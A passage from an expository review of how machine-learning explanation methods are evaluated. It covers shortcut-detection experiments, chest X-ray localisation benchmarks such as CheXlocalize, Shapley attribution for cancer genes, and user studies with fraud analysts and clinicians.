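In a second study, Clark and colleagues used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker and half of the vehicle pictures lighter. Networks trained on these had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 on images where brightness was unrelated to the category. The study measured the share of attribution that went to the lightness channel rather than to hue and saturation. For four of the methods, this share rose with the brightness of the test image,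 however the network had been trained. Deconvolution instead gave extra importance to lightness in both darkened and brightened images, but only for networks that had learned to use lightness.

### What happens to the earlier successes

A map that highlights a watermark is no longer, by itself, evidence that the model relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues may still have been right that the model used a watermark to recognize horses, but the map would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the model had ignored it. Someone who suspects a shortcut can test for it without a map by adding the pattern to images, or removing it, and recording how the output changes.

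The same doubt applies to benchmarks. Clark and colleagues warn that an artificial lesion that stands out in a scan may make explanation methods look better than they are. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues recorded are consistent with this, as is the higher share that SHAP gave to larger watermarks in Zhou and colleagues' study. But Zhou and colleagues also found that SHAP's share for watermarks rose as the same network became more accurate during training. A fixed property of the images, such as how much a watermark stands out, can't explain that rise.

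Audio studies have some of the controls that the older image studies lacked. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings of emotional speech. An explanation method located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the paper's example, a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, but gave more to the word "great", which revealed the speaker's happiness.

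Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, used sounds that naturally occur together, such as applause and laughter. They trained one model on applause with laughter and another on applause without it, and did the same for four other pairs of sounds. In four of the five pairs, the model did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so it had learned a shortcut. Their system kept the 10% of each clip that mattered most to the model, used six audio models to describe it, and used a language model to find recurring concepts in the descriptions. Without being told what to look for, the system clearly named three of the four shortcuts, but for the fourth, birds and wind, it produced only "continuous sound".

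This is the most encouraging result on unknown signals, though it covers only five pairs. The explanations of the control models also appear to come from clips without the accompanying sound, in which case they could not have included laughter. Explaining both models on the same clips, as Clark and colleagues did with images, would remove this concern. The pair of dogs and clocks partly addresses it, because the model had not learned that shortcut and the system did not report a clock.

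#### Limits of the watermark study

The similarity between confounded and balanced training is weaker evidence against the methods than it first appears, because a network trained on balanced data may use watermark pixels as suppressors, to cancel the watermark's effect on the image of the animal underneath. A faithful map would then highlight those pixels. RIW also ignores the sign of the scores, so a watermark that always pushes the output towards "dog" can get the same value as one whose positive and negative effects cancel out.

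The networks that had never seen a watermark are a better control, but an unfamiliar mark can affect their outputs too. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones. Clark and colleagues did not report how much adding the watermark changed each network's output, which is what the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues measures. Without that figure, we can't tell how much importance an explanation should have given the watermark in each case.

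The R² values also depend on the experiment's design. A watermark on every dog and no cat would have been a stronger shortcut, and its role in training might have explained more of the variation. If the watermark had been fainter, its presence would probably have explained less of it.

Clark and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on two tasks with ordinary photographs. They used the default settings for all five explanation methods, which pass signals backwards through the network. They did not test Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps are less likely to follow fine edges, or methods such as LIME that cover parts of the image and observe how the output changes.

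## Tests that compare explanations with expert knowledge

Experimenters know where a watermark is, but they have to alter the data to add it. With unaltered data, they can ask specialists to mark what should matter. For example, a radiologist outlines the diseased part of a scan, an explanation method produces a heat map of the same scan, and a program scores how well the two overlap. The outline shows where the disease is, but it doesn't show which parts of the scan the model uses.

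### Two overlap scores

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the expert's outline.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The experimenter keeps only the pixels above some threshold, which turns the map into a region, and then calculates

IoU = area in both the region and the outline ÷ area in at least one of them.

Suppose we divide a scan into 100 squares. The outline covers 20 of them, the map's region covers 30, and they share 10. Together they cover 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 squares, so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25. If the highest-scoring pixel is in one of the 10 shared squares, the map counts as a hit.

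A region much larger than the outline can't get a high IoU, however well it is centred. If it is six times as large, its IoU is at most 1/6, or 0.17. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew boxes around the areas highlighted by class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and found that the median box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's.

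### The chest X-ray benchmark

Saporta and colleagues introduced the CheXlocalize benchmark in 2022. It builds on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with labels for 14 observations. For the test set of 668 X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten types of finding. The networks were trained on the labels, without the outlines.

Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two gives a realistic target, because even experts don't reproduce each other's outlines.

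Saporta and colleagues tested seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven scored significantly below the radiologists. Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 24% lower than theirs, and its mean hit rate was 29% lower (about 0.57 against 0.81).

The gap between Grad-CAM's hit rate and the radiologists' varied widely by type of finding. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, Grad-CAM scored 0.82 and the radiologists 0.96. For support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, the rates were 0.36 and 0.93, although the network detected these devices very well (an AUROC of 0.97). The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's hit rate was 66% below the radiologists'.

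The Grad-CAM maps were worst at locating small findings and those with complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect this is partly because the maps were coarse. Each map had 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels wide.

### Results on the same images by 2026

In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) built a network that is easier to explain. It divides an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so each patch's score is its exact contribution to the result. The network classified the ten outlined findings about as well as an ordinary network of the same type, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908.

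The table gives hit rates on CheXlocalize. The "scaled" version of MedicalPatchNet multiplies the patch scores by the network's probability for the finding. Grad-CAM explains the ordinary network.

| Finding | Radiologists | MedicalPatchNet, raw | MedicalPatchNet, scaled | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.395 | 0.493 | 0.424 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.870 | 0.389 | 0.490 | 0.406 |
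| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.972 | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.510 | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.516 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.769 | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.957 | 0.320 | 0.419 | 0.392 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.718 | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 |
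| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 |
| Mean | 0.814 | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 |

Wienholt and colleagues report that MedicalPatchNet did best on nine of the ten findings, but they count the better of its two versions for each finding. The raw version, which has the highest mean, beat Grad-CAM on only four of the ten. Two of those four, lung lesion and pneumothorax, have very wide margins of error (0.50 to 1.00 for pneumothorax).

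MedicalPatchNet also scored below the 2022 Grad-CAM result. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.57 to 0.38 when the network changed, a larger difference than the one between the two methods in the table. Saporta and colleagues averaged the maps of several trained copies of their network, which may explain some of the drop.

The ranking by IoU depends on which cases are included. On X-rays where the finding was present and the map highlighted something, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.238 and scaled MedicalPatchNet scored 0.168. When Wienholt and colleagues also included false alarms and missed findings, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.054 and scaled MedicalPatchNet scored 0.069. False alarms and missed findings always score zero, so the wider average depends heavily on whether a map is blank when the finding is absent.

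In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from another hospital and tested them on 520 of the Stanford findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists, so the gap that Saporta and colleagues found remains.

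### How much position alone can score

Some findings nearly always appear in the same place, so a method can score well just by guessing the usual location. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Diagnosis*, using language models that can read images. They laid an 8-by-8 grid over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked it to choose a cell. A cell counted as a hit if at least half of it lay inside the finding's outline.

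Across nine findings, GPT-5 scored 49.7% and GPT-4 scored 39.1%, while random choice would have scored 11.9%. Wienholt and colleagues' results for the same findings average 39% for Grad-CAM and 48% for scaled MedicalPatchNet. The scoring rules differ slightly, but GPT-4 and GPT-5, which had no access to the classifier, did about as well as explanations of it. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 scored 89.1% by consistently choosing cells near the centre.

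Qiu's control measures this effect. It changes only the position of the box drawn from a map, by shifting it, placing it at random or centring it, and uses whichever option does best for each finding. On CheXlocalize, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM each beat the control on only two of eight findings, while the three radiologists beat it on four to seven. On ChestX-ray14, an older collection, a box in a fixed position was correct for every enlarged heart. Leaving out that finding lowered the average accuracy of class activation mapping from 0.49 to 0.42.

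A removal test can help distinguish an area that a network relies on from one that merely happens to cover the object. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains a network by dividing photographs into recurring parts, such as a dog's ears. On 43 photographs that the network classified as beagles, 95.0% of the area the method highlighted lay inside boxes that people had drawn around the dog, compared with 95.7% for a disc of the same size in the middle of the photograph. But replacing the highlighted area with pixels from another image changed the network's decision about 70 percentage points more often than replacing the same shape elsewhere, while the difference for the disc was 24 points.

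### The chest tube

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube to drain the air, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray that a network wrongly classified as showing a pneumothorax. All four explanation methods they tried highlighted the chest tube.

Suppose a network relies entirely on the tube, and a patient has both a tube and a pneumothorax. The radiologist's outline covers 8 squares out of 100, and the tube lies outside it. A faithful map highlights the tube, so it misses the outline and has an IoU of 0. Another map highlights the whole lung area, regardless of what the network relies on. This area covers 25 squares, including all 8 in the outline, so the map's IoU is 8/25 = 0.32. If its highest pixel falls at random within those 25 squares, its hit rate is also 32%. As with the hospital label, the unfaithful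 map scores higher.

A coarser reference makes this worse. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) has no outlines, so it measures the share of a Grad-CAM map that falls inside a fixed lung region. A map that highlighted the whole region would score 100%. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* also measures overlap with the whole lung, but acknowledges that this overlap doesn't show whether a method has located the disease.

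Qiu's own method, PACE, improved the overlap with radiologists' boxes at strict thresholds but was less faithful to the classifier. It multiplies the classifier's map by a second map, which marks areas that look unusual compared with other patients' X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels. When Qiu covered patches of the X-rays and recorded how the classifier's output changed, PACE matched those changes less well than either class activation mapping or Grad-CAM. This is to be expected, because the second map can contain information that the classifier doesn't use.

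### When agreement is useful evidence

If covering the area that experts outlined sharply lowers the model's output, and covering other areas of the same size does not, a faithful map should highlight the outlined area. Overlap between the map and the outline is then a reasonable measure of faithfulness, so experimenters could run this check first and score only the images that pass.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when a finding is small and its position varies between patients. A map that beats Qiu's control on such findings must contain information about the individual image. But the map may highlight a finding only because the finding is easy to see, as the edge filters did with watermarks, so the map should also beat a filter that ignores the model.

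If the goal is for the map to locate the disease, regardless of what the model used, overlap with the experts' outlines directly measures success. When maps repeatedly highlight something outside the outlines, such as a tube, developers have good reason to check whether the model relies on a shortcut.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that a particular output is correct. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from Stanford, from Hanoi and from the hospital where they had trained their networks. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive outputs were wrong. New patients' X-rays come without outlines, so the researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest area.

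At the training hospital, this measure separated correct positive outputs from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks, while the networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the map to a detector based on confidence changed the result very little, and the data rule out a gain of more than 0.011.

The map was more informative in Hanoi, but only for the convolutional network, where it scored 0.62 against 0.69 for confidence. There, 56.6% of the network's positive outputs were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by the map slightly raised the error rate. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure and a better one might reduce errors further, but these results don't support trusting an output because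 its heat map looks anatomically sensible.

### When the experts disagree

Disagreement between experts limits the score any method can reach. The radiologists' hit rate in CheXlocalize was 1.00 for pneumothorax but only 0.51 for consolidation. Their highest mean IoU for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. A method with a hit rate of 0.5 for consolidation may therefore be close to the limit.

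Grad-CAM's IoU for consolidation was more than twice the radiologists'. A broad map can overlap with one expert's loose outline more than another expert's tighter outline does, so the higher IoU doesn't show that Grad-CAM located the disease better than the radiologists did.

Differences in how experts draw outlines can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one radiologist outlines 10 squares and another outlines 40 that include those 10. A map that covers exactly the 10 squares has an IoU of 1 with the first outline and 0.25 with the second. A map that covers exactly the 40 has an IoU of 0.25 with the first and 1 with the second. Wienholt and colleagues describe a similar problem with enlarged hearts: radiologists tend to outline the whole heart, but a network may need only its edges.

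When several experts outline the same image independently, researchers can score a method against each outline and compare those scores with how well the experts match one another. ChestX-ray14 doesn't allow this because, as Qiu notes, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the label.

### More genes than patients

A gene-expression profile records how active each gene is in a tissue sample. A biologist may know that a gene plays a part in cancer, but can't look at one patient's profile and mark the values that determined the prognosis. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* uses data on 21,292 genes from 845 people with colorectal cancer. With about 25 genes for every patient, many different sets of genes could predict a relapse about equally well, and a model could rely on genes that appear on no published list.

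Less detailed biological knowledge can still help. The study uses an established system that sorts these tumours into four molecular subtypes, and it assumes that genes influence tumour stage, not the other way round.

The usual way to judge the importance of the genes is to leave them out. The study measures performance by the C-index, the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will relapse sooner, where 0.5 is chance. The full model scored 0.754 and a model without gene information scored 0.731. This small difference may understate the importance of the genes, because tumour stage is correlated with them and can partly replace them, as a copy of an input replaces the original in a removal test.

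Asymmetric Shapley values always add the genes before tumour stage, so the genes also get credit for their effect through stage. Suppose the model is 0.5G + D, where G is a gene score and D is the stage. Both are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6, and both equal 1 for this patient, so the output is 1.5. Marginal Shapley values give G a credit of 0.5, and ordinary conditional values give it 0.65. Asymmetric values add G first, so G gets 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and D gets the remaining 0.4.

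The study scores the correlated genes as a group, so it doesn't have to divide credit among them. It uses the 500 genes that vary most, and reports very similar results with all 21,292. To model how the genes relate to the clinical variables, it condenses the 500 into ten combined measures, which keep about half of the variation. The table shows how much each input contributes to the amount by which the model's C-index exceeds 0.5.

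| Input | Ordinary conditional values | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| All gene information | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| of which: activity of the 500 genes | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| of which: molecular subtype | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| of which: stage as predicted from the genes | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Actual tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The genes matter far more under both calculations than the drop of 0.023 suggested. Putting the genes before stage raises their share further, but most of the increase goes to the subtype and the predicted stage, not to the 500 genes themselves. The predicted stage was bound to gain because it is meant to capture what the genes and the stage have in common.

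The researchers assume the biology here, so they can't also use it to test the explanation. The larger share for the genes depends on the order that the researchers chose, so it can't confirm that order. They also warn against reading the values as causal effects without further assumptions. A real test would need knowledge that the method had not used, such as genes that laboratory experiments had linked to relapse. Even then, a low score for those genes could mean that the model had predicted relapse from other genes correlated with them.

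## Tests with people doing their real work

Suppose a fraud analyst has about a minute to decide whether a payment to an online shop is genuine. A model gives the payment a risk score, and an explanation lists the inputs that mattered most. Even a faithful explanation may be useless to her, for example because it lists things she had already noticed. Some researchers therefore grade the decisions people make with an explanation rather than the explanation itself.

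Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* that easier tests with people are poor substitutes for tests with people doing their real work. They cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which success at guessing a model's output from an explanation did not predict whether the explanation helped with a real task. People's opinions of the explanations did not predict this either, which is a reason for caution about ratings like those Adebayo and colleagues collected.

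Amarasinghe and colleagues set four requirements for a test of usefulness.

- **A real task:** people do the job that the deployed system will support, and the measure of success reflects what their organisation wants.
- **Real data:** the cases come from that job, with all their errors and complications.
- **Real users:** the participants do the job for a living, so they have the knowledge to use an explanation and provide a realistic baseline.
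- **Sound inference:** the experiment has the right comparison groups, enough cases to detect an effect, and an honest account of the uncertainty.

### The missing comparison

A well-known medical study met most of these requirements but lacked a crucial comparison group. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system built with data from about 53,000 procedures. Prescience predicts the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low and lists the factors that raise or lower that risk.

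Five practising anaesthesiologists looked at recorded surgeries and estimated the risk, either before the operation (198 cases) or for the next five minutes (523 cases). Each had help from Prescience on about half the cases and never saw the same case twice. The table gives the AUROC of the estimates.

| Prediction | Anaesthesiologists alone | With risk score and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
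| Any time during the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthesiologists did much better with help, but nobody saw the risk score without the explanation, so the results don't show whether the explanation itself helped. Anyone who ignored the explanation and copied the score would have reached 0.83 on the first task. If the score alone had raised the anaesthesiologists' performance to 0.72, the explanation would have added 0.04, whereas if the score alone had raised it to 0.80, the explanation would have lowered it by 0.04.

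What the study needed was the incremental effect of the explanation:

incremental effect = performance with data, output and explanation − performance with data and output.

Lundberg and colleagues also report that when the anaesthesiologists moved away from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. An explanation that encouraged them to use their own judgement could therefore have made their estimates less accurate.

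### Three fraud analysts

For *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with a large online retailer whose fraud model approves low-risk payments automatically, rejects the riskiest, and sends uncertain ones to human analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed past payments in three stages. They saw only the payment data in the first stage, the data and the model's score in the second, and the data, the score and an explanation in the third.

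The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) and TreeInterpreter, which follows a case down each tree and credits the inputs that changed the output along the way. Each explanation showed the six inputs with the largest scores, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine payments rejected | Average time |
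|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. However, Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the three methods and the score alone. They had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the gains were between 5.5 and 8.7. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrongly described the gain as statistically significant.

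The accuracy figures also depend on how the researchers chose the payments. They selected the sample so that about half of the payments were fraudulent, whereas the real share among payments that the analysts review is about 15%. Suppose the analysts had caught fraud and rejected genuine payments at the same rates as in the table, but with 15% fraud. Their accuracy with data only would have been

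0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × (100% − 15.7%) = 77.0%.

The same calculation gives 72.1% with the score, 78.1% with TreeInterpreter, 79.5% with TreeSHAP and 80.5% with LIME. Data alone would fall from first place to fourth, without any change in how the analysts treated either kind of payment. In practice, the analysts might also have behaved differently, since people who expect little fraud will approve more payments.

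### Counting the loss in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first study, ran a new experiment with the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods. They kept fraud at its real share of 15% and used 500 payments for each condition. The analysts could now escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work.

The new experiment also had two placebo conditions. In one, the "explanation" showed inputs picked at random from the larger set. In the other, it showed facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the time stamp or whether the amount contained a 4. If a placebo helps as much as a real explanation, the benefit must come from something other than the content, such as a prompt to think longer.

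Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so the researchers replaced it with percent dollar regret (PDR) as their main measure. PDR is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. The researchers used sales records and conversations with the analysts to estimate the following consequences for a payment of value v.

- An approved genuine payment brings in v now and another 3v from the customer's future purchases, so 4v in total.
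- A rejected genuine payment loses 0.8v on average. The retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases, and 0.5v + 0.1 × 3v = 0.8v.
- An approved fraudulent payment costs 3v. This includes the lost goods, the fees, and the risk of attracting more fraud.
- A rejected fraudulent payment costs nothing.
- An escalated payment counts as a correct decision, but adds ten minutes to the time.

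The measure is then

PDR = (0.8 × value of genuine payments rejected + 3 × value of fraudulent payments approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine payments).

Suppose two analysts review the same five payments.

| Payment | Possible revenue | Analyst A | A's loss | Analyst B | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, genuine | $400 | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
| $50, genuine | $200 | Rejects | $40 | Rejects | $40 |
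| $200, genuine | $800 | Escalates | $0 | Escalates | $0 |
| $20, fraudulent | $0 | Approves | $60 | Rejects | $0 |
| $80, fraudulent | $0 | Rejects | $0 | Approves | $240 |
| Total | $1,400 | | $100 | | $280 |

Both analysts are right about three payments out of five, so they have the same accuracy. But A's regret is 100/1,400, or 7.1%, while B's is 280/1,400, or 20%, because B let the larger fraud through.

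The measure relies on rough estimates. For instance, the 50% chance of losing a sale is an assumption that both outcomes are equally likely. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with many other values, and no combination produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

### What the explanations changed

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
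|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

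The score by itself saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment (p = 0.0001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect) and raised their accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). If the average times include the ten-minute penalty, as the paper implies, about 22 of those 28 seconds came from escalating fewer payments. Regret did not change significantly, because the analysts caught about the same share of fraud as before and mainly rejected fewer genuine payments, a mistake that costs less than missing fraud.

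Adding a real explanation to the score did not significantly change regret or accuracy. It slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). The 6-second slowdown with LIME was not significant. Regret with random inputs was 9.0%, almost the same as with the score alone and slightly lower than with any of the real methods.

The analysts nevertheless tended to be more confident when they saw real explanations. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, and the increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. Their confidence was lower with the placebos, so they could evidently tell a sensible explanation from nonsense. But greater confidence did not lead them to escalate fewer payments, and LIME had the highest regret even though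 it left them most confident.

#### How much the experiment can rule out

The regret figures are imprecise, because each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments and a single large one can move the total. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) recalculated them with 90% confidence intervals. Regret was 9.2% with the score (6.8% to 11.2%) and 9.7% with TreeSHAP (7.8% to 11.6%). If we combine these margins, the true effect of TreeSHAP could be anything from a cut of about 2.4 points, which would remove about a quarter of the loss, to a rise of about 3.4. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that two of the methods slowed these analysts down, but only weak evidence that explanations can't save money.

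Only three analysts took part, and the company had no others for this work. The researchers randomly assigned payments to conditions, but all three analysts went through the stages in the same order. Practice should make people faster, so it can't explain why the analysts slowed down when they started seeing explanations. But the order may have affected the comparison between methods, since TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last. By the time they reached the placebos, the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanation panel.

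In interviews after the experiment, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense, while another read each one carefully and checked it. Analysts might do less of this checking on a normal working day. But they also normally get regular feedback on their mistakes, and might learn from it when an explanation is worth reading.

Explanations did not improve accuracy in either the 2021 or the 2022 fraud study. The effect of the score changed direction, from an 11-point loss of accuracy in 2021 to a gain of almost 6 points in 2022. The share of fraud, the option to escalate and the sample size all changed between the experiments, so the difference in results can't be credited to the new measure or to any other single change.

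### Simulated users

The second fraud study took 3,500 expert decisions to test three explanation methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes a cheaper first step called SimEvals, in which a machine-learning model takes the place of the human participants.

1. Collect everything that a participant would see, such as the payment data, the fraud score and the explanation.
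2. Train a new model to give the right answer (fraud or not) from that information.
3. Measure how well it does on new cases.
4. Repeat this for each explanation method, and once without any explanation.

If an explanation doesn't improve the simulated user's performance, it probably adds little that would help with the task. An explanation comes entirely from the model and the inputs, so it can only make existing information about the payment easier to use.

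Martin and colleagues tried this on the fraud task. For each condition, they trained a simulated user on 1,000 payments and tested it on the 500 the analysts had seen, except that the condition without explanations used other payments. The table gives each simulated user's regret and that of the retailer's own fraud model on the same test payments.

| Condition | Fraud model by itself | Simulated user | Analysts |
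|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

None of the methods differed significantly from the score alone, for the simulated users or for the analysts. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for the approach, but it is rather weak, because two experiments with wide margins of error will often both show no significant difference. More convincing evidence would be a case where the simulation predicts that a method will help and people then do better with it.

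The simulated users and the analysts also ranked the conditions differently. The simulated users did best with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, while the analysts did best with no explanation. For individual payments, the simulated users' outputs predicted the analysts' decisions with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.73, and the raw fraud score did about equally well (0.70 to 0.73). Martin and colleagues stress that SimEvals measure the information in an explanation and are not meant to copy how people decide.

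LIME's poor result in the analysts' experiment may be due to the payments being harder to judge in that condition. The fraud model had a regret of 16.4% on the payments in the LIME condition, against 10.2% on those in the TreeInterpreter condition (first column).

A simulated user never gets tired or distracted, so a method that works well in simulation may not help people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, adds that simulated users lack people's cognitive biases and concludes that simulations can't yet replace real participants. An expert may also benefit from an explanation that didn't help the simulated user, by connecting it with background knowledge that the simulated user lacks.

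Simulations can also suggest new designs. When Martin and colleagues hid the payment data and left only the score and the explanation, regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. LIME tends to list the same inputs for every payment, which makes its explanations less informative by themselves. Given the TreeInterpreter result, analysts might save time by reading six well-chosen inputs instead of all 112, though nobody has tested this with the analysts.

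Researchers can also screen explanations by estimating the most that anyone could gain from them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does this for two earlier experiments, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and whether texts were positive or negative. It estimates that full use of the information in the texts could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15%, respectively, over what people achieved with only the AI's prediction. If the maximum gain is close to zero, a user study of explanations is hardly worth running.

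### Expert trials from 2025 and 2026

Few studies in medicine yet isolate the incremental effect of explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, none of which examined whether explanations changed clinical decisions. SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesia, where Lundberg and colleagues did their early work. However, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) finds no standard way of evaluating the explanations.

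Studies that compare explanations with the model's output alone tend to find small gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

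#### Skin cancer

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer gain. The AI system learned from images on which dermatologists had marked the usual signs of melanoma, so it can explain a diagnosis in dermatologists' terms and show where each sign appears. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with its explanation as well (p = 0.013).

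With eight images of each kind, one more correct diagnosis raises balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. The average gain of 2.8 points is therefore less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Even this gain is hard to attribute to the explanations, because every dermatologist saw the same images twice, first with the diagnosis alone and later with the explanation. Part of the gain could come from the second look. Chanda and colleagues answer that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look can help even someone who doesn't remember the first. Giving half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have shown whether the second look contributed.

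An earlier experiment by the same group had found no significant gain from explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed its data and reached the same conclusion, but found that accuracy rose by 3 points when human and AI judgements were collected independently and then combined. This procedure beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons from several datasets. Even a helpful explanation may therefore not be the best way to use a model's output.

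#### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled of the recent expert trials, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups, so no one's earlier experience with another condition could affect the result. All diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

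The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the bare diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 12.2 points more accurate than the group without help. The list of five brought no significant benefit over working without help.

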